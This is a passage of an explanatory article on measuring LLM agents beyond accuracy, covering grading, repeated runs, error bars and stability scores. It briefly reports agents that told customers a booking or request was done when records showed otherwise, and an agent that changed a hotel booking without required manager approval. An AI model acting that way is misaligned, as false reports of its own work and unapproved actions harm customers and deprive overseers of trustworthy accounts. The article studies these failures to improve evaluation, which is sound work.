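# Measuring LLM agents beyond accuracy: stability, bias, confidence and cost

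## What an agent's accuracy score says and leaves out

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates text. An LLM agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a database search or a command that issues a refund, and acting on the results. Developers and buyers mostly compare agents by accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. An agent that fails most of its tasks is of little use whatever its other merits. But two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in whether they would succeed again on the same request, whose requests they get wrong, how much warning they give before a failure and how much they cost to run.

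By late 2026 agents were doing both programming and ordinary office work. In McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. About two in ten of all respondents were scaling up agents that write software. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, produced 64% of the text that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined as of June. Agents generate a lot of text per job, so their share of the jobs is probably smaller. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* covers an analysis of 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Anthropic's office agent, about half of which were business operations and text-based work. Customer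 service is another common use. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* reported on 1 December 2026 that Amazon's cloud business had added refund-processing agents to its customer-service product.

### One task, from request to database record

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 115 tasks in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. A second language model plays Davis, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

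The agent has the shop's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. A successful run goes roughly as follows. The agent looks up the order and finds the bottle at $54.04. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot have both. The agent works out that the exchange would save $41.64 and gives Davis the two figures. Davis chooses to return the bottle. After Davis confirms, the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the credit card for the refund. The order's status in the database changes to "return requested".

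The *task* here is the request and the rule for success. The *scaffold* is the code and prompts around the model that give it tools, memory and a loop. The code sends each tool call to the database, returns the result to the model and asks for the next step, until the conversation ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and scaffold together, so a model's score in one scaffold may not hold in another. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task, which other authors call a trial, attempt or rollout. The *grader* decides whether the run succeeded, and can be a piece of code, another language model or a person.

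For the water bottle, the grader is code. The final database must be identical to the one correct outcome, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". A run that passes both checks scores 1, and any other run scores 0. The grader checks the database because an agent's own account may be false. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tells the customer a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation.

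Nothing else about the run affects the score. The agent can phrase its messages and look up as many records as it likes. It could also break the shop's policy by skipping the step where Davis confirms the return and still score 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Graders can also fail good runs. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader failed it. A "success" in any agent score is a run that passed the grader, so it helps to know what the grader checked before relying on the score.

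### Pass@1

The usual accuracy score for agents is *pass@1*, the average success rate over all tasks. If c of a task's n runs succeed, its success rate is c/n. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 8 and 3 times. The rates are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, so pass@1 is 0.70. Many benchmarks run each task only once, which gives a rougher estimate of pass@1. The "1" distinguishes the score from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do.

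Pass@1 suits work where the user gets one attempt and each attempt either succeeds or fails, such as recording the right return for a shop or repairing a program so that it passes its tests. The average weights every task equally, so a mix-up over a $5 mug counts as much as one over a $900 sofa. Adding easy tasks to the test also raises the score, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Precision, recall and F1

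Some jobs don't have a single right or wrong result. For example, an agent at an insurance company might read 1,000 claims to flag the 60 that need investigation. It flags 50 claims, 40 of them correctly, and misses 20. Grading the whole batch as pass or fail would be too crude, because one missed claim would fail an otherwise excellent run. The share of claims sorted correctly avoids that problem, but this agent would score 97% and an agent that flagged nothing would score 94%.

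Precision and recall avoid this by ignoring the 930 harmless claims that the agent rightly left alone. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that deserved a flag, and *recall* is the share of deserving claims that got one:

precision = 40 / 50 = 0.80

recall = 40 / (40 + 20) = 0.67

*F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73

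F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one. An agent that flagged all 1,000 claims would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.06. The ordinary average of the two is 0.53, but F1 is 0.11.

F1 suits jobs where an agent has to pick out a few items from many, such as suspect claims, security flaws in a code base or relevant clauses in a contract, but it treats precision and recall as equally valuable. Suppose a second agent flags 72 claims, 48 of them correctly, and misses 12 fraudulent ones. Its precision is 0.67 and its recall 0.80, the reverse of the first agent's, so its F1 is also 0.73. An insurer that loses heavily on each missed fraud would want the second agent, while one with too few investigators might well prefer the first. Anyone reporting F1 should therefore report precision and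 recall too.

### Four things the scores leave out

Two shop agents can both have a pass@1 of 0.80 on the same 100 tasks but fail in different ways. One might pass every run of 80 tasks and fail every run of the other 20, while the other passes about four runs in five on every task. The shop can find out which 20 kinds of request the first agent gets wrong and send them to staff. It can't predict which requests the second agent will get wrong, and a customer who asks twice may get two different answers. The second pattern is common. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that agents able to solve a task often fail it on another try. Measures of *stability* show how consistent the outcome, steps and cost are across repeated runs of the same task.

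An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups. For example, an agent serving 1,000 customers might fail 40 of the 800 who write in standard English and 60 of the 200 who write in another dialect. Its accuracy is 90%, but its failure rate is 5% for the first group and 30% for the second. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a large comparison known as HELM, found real gaps of this type. The most accurate model on its test of dialect text, Meta's OPT, scored 1.506 bits per byte on White English and 2.114 on African American English. (Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The test measured text prediction, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be in an agent's decisions, but it does show that the most accurate model can still do worse on one group's text. Measures of *bias* compare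 how an agent treats different groups, often by giving it copies of one case that differ only in a cue such as the customer's name.

Accuracy also leaves out whether an agent warns of its likely failures. Suppose two agents are each 90% accurate, getting 10 refunds in 100 wrong. The first marks 12 runs as doubtful, including all 10 failures, so a clerk can catch every error by checking those 12. The second reports 95% confidence on every run, so the clerk has to check all 100 to be sure of catching every error. Measures of *confidence* compare an agent's stated chance of success with how often it actually succeeds, and test whether its successes get higher confidence than its failures.

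The simplest thing an accuracy score leaves out is cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 scored 30% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost, in September 2025 prices. A ranking by accuracy puts GPT-5 ahead but leaves out the difference in price. Over 1,000 such tasks, GPT-5 would complete about 30 more than o4-mini for about five times the money, which may be well worth it in drug research but not in routine reporting. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, about 20% of respondents said that running costs had constrained their use of AI. Measures of *cost* compare the money spent on an agent's runs, including failed ones, with the work it completes.

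Agents can also go wrong in ways these four families do not cover. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also lists robustness, meaning how performance holds up under rewording or tool failures, and safety, which includes how much harm a failure does. In HELM, one model's score on a question-answering test fell from 72.6% to 38.9% after small changes to the text, such as typos. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card to book flights, and a plain success rate counts such a run the same as one in which the agent gave up.

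### How agent testing came back to one number

Researchers had already argued for using several measures at once to evaluate language models that only answered prompts. HELM scored 30 models on 16 core uses, such as answering questions and retrieving information, for accuracy, calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success rate), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It covered 98 of the 112 possible pairings of use and measure. Liang and colleagues wanted to measure the other six qualities on the same material as accuracy so that readers could see any trade-offs. Benchmarks for agents then mostly went back to a single success rate. Even τ-bench, which introduced pass^k, has pass@1 as its main figure. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues found that leaderboards typically concentrated on accuracy and that evaluations rarely reported cost. Average success was still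 the dominant measure when Rabanser and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026. Expense is probably one reason. HELM's 17 million queries cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, a little under $2 each, and measuring stability means paying to run the same task many times.

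## Setting up the test: grading, repeated runs and error bars

Anyone testing an agent has to decide what the grader looks at, how to stop one run from affecting the next, how many tasks and runs to pay for, and how to calculate the margin of error. Getting any of these choices wrong can change an agent's score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Grading the records an agent leaves

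*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a test in which a traveller with a $1,450 hotel booking wants to move from a suite to a deluxe room, which a manager must approve first. In 15 of 20 runs, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B made the change without that approval. The agent updated the room, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller that the change was done. A grader that read only the conversation might well have passed all 15 runs. In an opposite case, from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field was still empty.

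Both tests ran on ThinkingBox, Microsoft's system for testing agents on business tasks. It grades agents on the records they leave. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 18 models on 507 tasks. The tasks cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, IT support at a bank, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. Each model attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

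As in τ-bench, each task has one correct final database, and code compares it with the one the agent leaves. The comparison catches wrong values, missing updates and extra changes, such as a duplicate ticket or an edit to another customer's order. In 30 of the tasks the final message also has to meet a requirement, so a language model answers a yes-or-no question about it. For the quiet room, the question is whether the agent said that the request depends on availability. A run succeeds only if it passes every check:

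V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each check c is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the verdict V is 0 if any check fails. An agent that changed the right room and refunded the right amount but left the ticket open would score 0, the same as an agent that did nothing.

The order of the tool calls doesn't normally affect the grade. Microsoft decided against comparing the calls with a reference solution, because an agent can open the ticket before the booking, skip an unnecessary lookup or retry after an error and still finish the job correctly.

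Weaker signs of success are very misleading. Li and colleagues looked back at 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent made at least one tool call that changes records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response was also free of errors. A grader that relied on those signs would have passed most of the failures. In 43% of the failed runs, the database contained changes that should not have been there.

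Grading on records also has gaps. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the final message doesn't affect the score, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. The method also needs a single correct final state. Li and colleagues left out requests with several defensible outcomes, so their scores don't show how agents handle them. For work such as a research report, there is no database to compare, so testers have to use human graders or language models.

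### Checking the grader

A grader written in code can still be wrong, and its errors distort other measures as well as accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions. They found that accuracy was clearly higher on these 26 tasks than on the full set, and that the agents' stated confidence matched their results better.

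The flawed tasks had made agents look overconfident. Suppose an agent completes 45 of 50 tasks correctly and reports 90% confidence on each. If the expected answers are wrong for 10 of those 45, the grader records only 35 successes, or 70%. The agent then appears overconfident by 20 percentage points, even though its confidence matched its true success rate.

When answers are text, a grader that compares strings can mark correct ones wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6% when its answer had to match the expected text exactly, and 81.5% when the grader also accepted answers that contained the expected text or were contained in it. Even the looser rule rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul".

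A language model can recognize that those two answers are the same, but its verdicts may change when it grades the same answers again. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of programs for evaluating agents, choosing the better one or calling a tie on each of several points, such as code quality. Across three runs, it gave the same verdict every time on only 76.3% of judgments. Because Claude was judging evaluation software rather than agents' runs, a simple pass-or-fail grader may do better or worse. Claude's agreement with human experts also depended heavily on the question. It matched the majority in 97.5% of cases on which program's metrics were more relevant, but in only 50% on which plan was better. A narrow question with a clear answer, like the one about room availability, is probably much safer than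 a request to rate overall quality.

An inconsistent grader makes a stable agent look unstable. If an agent succeeds every time but the grader wrongly fails 5% of its runs at random, the chance that all 20 runs of a task pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The agent would then seem to fail at least once on about 64% of tasks. Testers can measure how much of the variation comes from the grader by having it grade the same saved runs several times.

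Some checks are quick enough to do before any large test. An agent that does nothing should fail every task that requires a change, and a correct solution written by a person should pass. Someone should also read a sample of full transcripts, including both passes and failures. Li and colleagues did this for ThinkingBox and revised a task only if a transcript showed a fault in the task or the grader. Removing tasks just because models fail them would inflate the scores.

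### Keeping runs separate

Repeated runs are only useful if each one starts from the same state. Suppose one run refunds an order and the next run uses the same database. The agent then finds the order already refunded, and its result reflects the previous run as much as its own ability. ThinkingBox avoids this by giving every run a fresh copy of the records and its own tool processes, and it shuts those processes down when the run ends. Mehta used a simpler setup in which the search tools only read from a fixed collection of text. Most business agents change records, so their testers need something like the ThinkingBox approach.

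Developers can adjust the randomness in a model's choice of words through a setting called temperature. Contrary to a common assumption, runs that start from the same place can differ even at a temperature of 0, partly because rounding in the calculations can vary with the load on the server. A higher temperature doesn't guarantee variation either. Mehta found that Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence of actions in over 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, until a change to a second setting restored the randomness. It is worth checking that repeated runs vary, and testing with the settings that customers will get. Rabanser and colleagues used a temperature of 0 wherever the model allowed it, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the stability of agents that are most accurate at a higher temperature.

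In tests that involve conversation, the simulated customer also varies. GPT-5.4-mini plays every customer in ThinkingBox and words its replies differently each time. This is closer to real use, but it can add errors that have nothing to do with the agent. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of these replies, and the checkers flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample, so the true rate may be lower. The checkers flagged 24% of replies in conversations with GPT-5.2 and under 1% in those with Qwen3.6-27B, which suggests that the simulated customer's errors may hurt some agents more than others.

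Testers also need a rule for runs that crash. ThinkingBox retries some server errors up to five times and then counts the run as a failure. Counting them this way makes sense for a buyer, whose customers will suffer from outages whatever the cause, but a developer comparing two models would want to know how many failures came from outages.

### Changing the conditions on purpose

Identical runs can't show what happens when a customer phrases a request differently or a tool stops responding. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested this as well as stability. Their study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted the 26 clean τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps. For each model and benchmark, the researchers:

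- ran every task five times without changes
- ran five rewordings of each task, written by GPT-4o to keep the same meaning
- made tools and logins fail, with a probability of 20%
- changed the format of the tools, such as the names of fields
- asked the agent after it finished how confident it was in its result.

A language model also checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones, capping the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when tools fail has a fault robustness of 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but many lost more when the task was reworded, even though the rewording didn't change what they had to do.

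Every measure comes from the same tasks, so a reader can compare an agent's stability with its robustness and confidence. But the study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold might have produced a different pattern. The study also used only 26 τ-bench tasks, which leaves a large margin of error.

### How many tasks and how many runs

Suppose a test has T tasks and the agent runs each one K times. Each task has a true success rate θ, the share of runs that would succeed if the agent repeated the task endlessly. The agent's score is its average result over all T × K runs.

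Part of the error in that score comes from the choice of tasks, which may be easier or harder than the work they represent. The *between-task variance*, B, is the variance of θ across tasks. The rest of the error comes from chance in individual runs. A run scores 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its score is θ(1 − θ). The *within-task variance*, W, is the average of θ(1 − θ) over all tasks.

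Averaging K runs of a task divides the luck by K but leaves the task as easy or hard as it was. The average result on a randomly chosen task therefore has a variance of B + W/K. Averaging over T independent tasks divides all of that by T:

variance of the score = B/T + W/(T × K)

Li and colleagues use the same formula for ThinkingBox. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, and the score plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. Take 100 tasks, a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10:

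K = 1: √(0.0015 + 0.0010) = 0.050, or 5.0 points

K = 5: √(0.0015 + 0.0002) = 0.041, or 4.1 points

K = 20: √(0.0015 + 0.00005) = 0.039, or 3.9 points

Going from 5 runs to 20 quadruples the bill and barely changes the error. Even endless runs would leave it at 3.9 points, because they can't show whether these 100 tasks are typical. New tasks do much more for the average:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
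|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.1 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3.9 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 |

With the same variances and five runs, the standard error would be 8.1 points on the Princeton study's 26 τ-bench tasks and 3.2 points on its 165 GAIA tasks. Small gaps between models on τ-bench are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

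Adding tasks is much better value than repeating them, but repeats are still useful because with a single run per task, an agent that always fails the same tasks looks just like one that fails unpredictably.

Repeated runs can also reveal instability behind a steady average. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on the same 32 test cases for coding agents. The overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. The researchers chose a mid-range model to bring out this kind of variation, so a stronger or weaker model might show less.

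Five runs can still make an unreliable agent look stable. If its true success rate on a task is 80%, it will pass all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), but it will pass 20 in a row only about 1% of the time. With a limited budget, it is sensible to run many tasks a few times each, then spend extra runs on the tasks where an occasional failure would be serious.

### Working out the error bar

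To estimate the standard error, the tester averages the runs of each task, takes the standard deviation of those averages and divides by √T. This doesn't require knowing B and W. The result includes both sources of error because the averages already reflect random variation between runs.

The usual mistake is to count every run as independent evidence. Twenty runs of one hotel booking are a good measure of how an agent handles that booking, but not of how it will handle the next customer's request. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% on ThinkingBox over 10,140 runs. If those runs were all independent, the standard error would be √(0.665 × 0.335 / 10,140), or 0.5 points. Li and colleagues report 1.9 points, about four times as much.

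*Resampling by task*, a form of the bootstrap, handles this without a formula. A program draws 507 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 507 in the test, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 20 results for each task it draws and computes the score. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the scores form the 95% confidence interval. For Claude Opus 5, the interval runs from 62.8% to 70.2%. The same program can produce intervals for measures that have no simple error formula. If a test contains groups of near-identical tasks, such as ten versions of one refund request, the program should draw whole groups.

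These intervals describe how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. Someone who only wants to know whether a score would hold up on a rerun of the same tasks can drop the B/T term, which leaves √0.0010, or 3.2 points, for 100 tasks run once each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports a direct measurement from 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Even at a temperature of 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points, close to the 1.4 that the formula gives for 500 tasks with a within-task variance of 0.10. Published improvements are often only 2 or 3 points, so some of them may be due entirely to chance.

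### Comparing two agents

Agents that attempt the same tasks tend to do badly on the same ones. A *paired comparison* cancels out this shared difficulty by subtracting one agent's average score from the other's on each task. The standard error of the lead is then the standard deviation of those differences divided by √T, where T is the number of tasks.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks five times, with the same variances as before, and one leads by 7 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of √(0.34 / 100), or 5.8 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −4 to 18, so the agents could easily be equal. Now suppose their true success rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.8. Comparing the agents task by task, which needs no extra runs, lowers the variance of the difference on each task to 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.8) + 2 × 0.10 / 5 = 0.10. The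 standard error is then 3.2 points and the interval runs from about 1 to 13, so the lead is probably real.

Repeated runs also help more in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing removes most of the variation between tasks, so random variation between runs makes up more of what remains. In this example, the standard error falls from 5.1 points with one run per task to 3.2 with five and 2.6 with twenty.

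Without repeated runs, a ranking of models with close scores is unreliable. Mehta had ten runs per question for each of the four models, and simulated 10,000 single-run tests by picking one of the ten at random each time. In 29.3% of these tests, the models came out in a different order from the one based on all the runs. The top two models were only 1.9 points apart and the bottom two 1.5, so most of the errors were probably swaps between models with close scores. A test of models with wider gaps would get the order wrong less often. The simulation used the same 200 questions throughout, so it leaves out errors that come from the choice of questions.

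The problem can be worse on longer jobs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares many agent set-ups on four scientific tasks. In 42% of set-up and task combinations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. With failed runs included, differences between set-ups explained only 39.4% of the variance in scores. This share is known as the *reliability* of a single run. Averaging K runs raises a reliability of r to Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r), so five runs would raise it from 0.39 to 0.76.

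One task can also produce much of a lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set-up that beat another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. There were no repeated runs, so nobody could tell whether the result on that task reflected a real strength. Listing the difference for each task would at least have shown readers where the lead came from.

Models that tie on average can also differ greatly on particular kinds of task. On ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.4 by 1.1 points, well within the error. But on the 104 hotel-booking tasks, GPT-5.4 led by 18 points, more than three times the standard error even without pairing. A hotel chain should give more weight to the hotel-booking result.

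Testers can work out how large a test they need before paying for it. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error of the lead must be no more than that difference divided by 2.8. With the paired agents above and five runs per task, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 80 tasks, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 870. With one run per task, the figures are roughly 200 and 2,300. This uses fewer runs in total, but it requires far more tasks than most companies have and cannot measure stability.

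## Measuring stability across repeated runs

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 60% on ten tasks when one solves the same six every time and the other has a 60% chance of solving each task. Running every task several times reveals the difference.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers can estimate pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed) from the same recorded runs. Suppose c of a task's n runs succeeded. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of those runs, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these picks, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. So:

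pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The score for a whole test is the average of its tasks' scores. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n, the success rate used for pass@1. The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of three tasks with 10, 8 and 3 successes in ten runs each. There are 120 ways to pick three runs from ten.

| Successes in 10 runs | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
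|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 − 0/120 = 1.00 | 120/120 = 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 1 − 0/120 = 1.00 | 56/120 = 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 − 35/120 = 0.71 | 1/120 = 0.01 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

Pass^5 and pass@5 distinguish the two agents with a pass@1 of 60%. The steady agent always solves the same six tasks, so its pass^5 and pass@5 are both 0.60. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task, so its pass^5 is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99.

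Pass@k makes the erratic agent look better and pass^k makes it look worse, so the right choice depends on the agent's job. Pass@k suits jobs where a reliable check can pick out a successful run. If a coding agent writes five versions of a program and a good set of tests finds the one that works, the other four do little harm. An agent that issues refunds has no such check, and each run changes a real customer's account, so pass^k is the better measure. Pass^k falls as k rises for any agent that sometimes fails, so reported scores should include the value of k.

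### Repeat success on business tasks

Li and colleagues ran each ThinkingBox task 20 times, which is enough to show the gap directly. The table sorts the tasks by whether a model passed all, only some or none of those runs.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
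| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Kimi-K3 solved 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 68 of them in every run. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7 points on pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 runs on 231 tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so on 128. Both gaps are well outside the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra is much closer to the steady agent, with the same result in all 20 runs on 75% of tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4. A company that could identify the tasks GPT-6 Astra always fails and send them to staff might well prefer it despite its lower average.

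A company shouldn't expect to reach a model's pass@20 just by retrying. Every ThinkingBox run starts with clean records, but a second attempt in a live system starts with the records as the first attempt left them, including any unwanted changes.

### A shortcut that inflates pass^k

The table gives counts of tasks because the published pass^20 scores are misleading. Li and colleagues report 30.6% for GPT-5.4, but it passed all 20 runs on only 128 of 507 tasks, or 25.2%. The figures differ because they estimate pass^k for each task as (c/n)^k, which treats the observed success rate as the true one. A task with 19 passes in 20 runs then adds 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 to the total. Under the formula with C(c, k), it adds nothing, because one of the 20 runs failed.

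They chose the shortcut because the exact formula gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to tell weak models apart. But the shortcut overestimates the chance of passing every run, on average. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 90%, its chance of passing 20 runs in a row is 0.12, but the shortcut, applied to 20 runs, gives an average of 0.26. Grok-4.3 has a published pass^20 of 0.7% although it didn't pass all 20 runs on any task.

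The published figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5%, matches its count of 241 tasks exactly. Because it passed only some runs on another 160 tasks, an exact match would be very unlikely under the shortcut, so the table of results probably mixes the two formulas. If so, comparing the published percentages would be unfair to Claude Opus 5. Comparing the counts avoids this problem, as does choosing a k well below the number of runs. With 20 runs per task, the exact formula for pass^5 is unbiased and gives a score above zero to any task with at least five successes.

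### Outcome stability

Pass^k depends on both how often an agent succeeds and how consistent it is. An agent that fails every run has a pass^k of 0, even though its results never vary. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on accuracy in this way, so they defined separate scores for the stability of an agent's outcomes, steps and use of resources. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the agent is more stable.

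For outcomes, they start with the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the task's success rate. The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives:

outcome stability = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of its task scores. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. Both agents have a pass@1 of 60%, but the steady one, which gets the same result on a task in every run, scores 1.00, while the erratic one, which passes each task 60% of the time, scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

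In practice, testers have to estimate p from K runs, which pushes the score up. The expected result is:

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent that passes or fails each run with equal probability has a true stability of 0. But five runs can't split evenly, so its measured score is always higher. A 3–2 split scores 0.04, a 4–1 split scores 0.36 and a 5–0 split scores 1. Weighted by how often each split happens, the average is 0.20. The erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04.

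Rabanser and colleagues used five runs, so this affects all their outcome scores. It doesn't favour one model over another, because every model had the same number of runs, but it does make all of them look steadier than they are. It also means that a score from five runs isn't comparable with one from 20. A simple correction fixes both problems:

corrected score = (K × score − 1) / (K − 1)

With five runs, a score of 0.60 becomes (5 × 0.60 − 1) / 4 = 0.50, and the coin-flip agent's 0.20 becomes 0.

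### Stable and wrong

An agent that fails a task on every run gets the maximum outcome stability score for that task. MiniMax-M2.5 failed all 20 runs on 504 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, so its outcome stability is at least 0.99, although its pass@1 was 0.2%. Part of GPT-6 Astra's stability also comes from the 147 tasks it never solved, about three times as many as GPT-5.4. Reports of outcome stability should therefore always include accuracy.

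A steady failure is easier to fix than an occasional one, because a developer can reproduce the error, fix it and confirm that the fix worked. A failure that appears once in 20 runs is hard to study. But steady failures are harder to spot without a good grader. If an agent misreads a refund policy the same way every time, running it again produces the same wrong refund, and the agreement between runs may make people trust the agent more.

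### Stability of steps and cost

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes. This matters to an auditor checking that the agent followed the rules, and to a developer trying to find where a run went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure the route in two ways.

*Action-mix stability* compares how often each type of action appears, ignoring the order. For each pair of runs, it takes the share of each action type in one run (P) and in the other (Q), and the average of the two (M). The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far apart they are:

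JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence between two runs is 0 if their shares of each action type are identical and 1 if they have no action types in common. The stability score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs and all tasks.

*Action-order stability* compares the lists of actions from each pair of runs on the same task. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one list into the other, and divides it by the length of the longer list. The score is 1 minus the average of this result over all pairs and tasks.

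Suppose a shop's agent handles the same refund three times:

- Run A looks up the order, reads the returns policy and issues the refund.
- Run B reads the policy, looks up the order and issues the refund.
- Run C looks up the order and issues the refund.

| Pair | Action mix | Action order |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 |
| A and C | 0.81 | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |

Swapping two lookups is harmless, but skipping the policy check could lead to a wrong refund. Yet the swap counts as the bigger change under the action-order score. Neither score weights actions by importance, so a shop that requires a policy check should test for it directly.

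*Resource stability* covers resources such as money, time and calls to the model. For each one, testers divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean to get the coefficient of variation (CV). The score is e^(−average CV). If four runs cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60 cents, the mean and standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the CV is 1 and the score is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. Rabanser and colleagues use only successful runs, so that a run that crashed early doesn't count as a cheap one.

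They also combine the scores into one figure that weights outcomes, steps and resources equally. An agent with very steady steps but unsteady outcomes can get a respectable average, so the separate scores are worth looking at.

### Why identical requests give different runs

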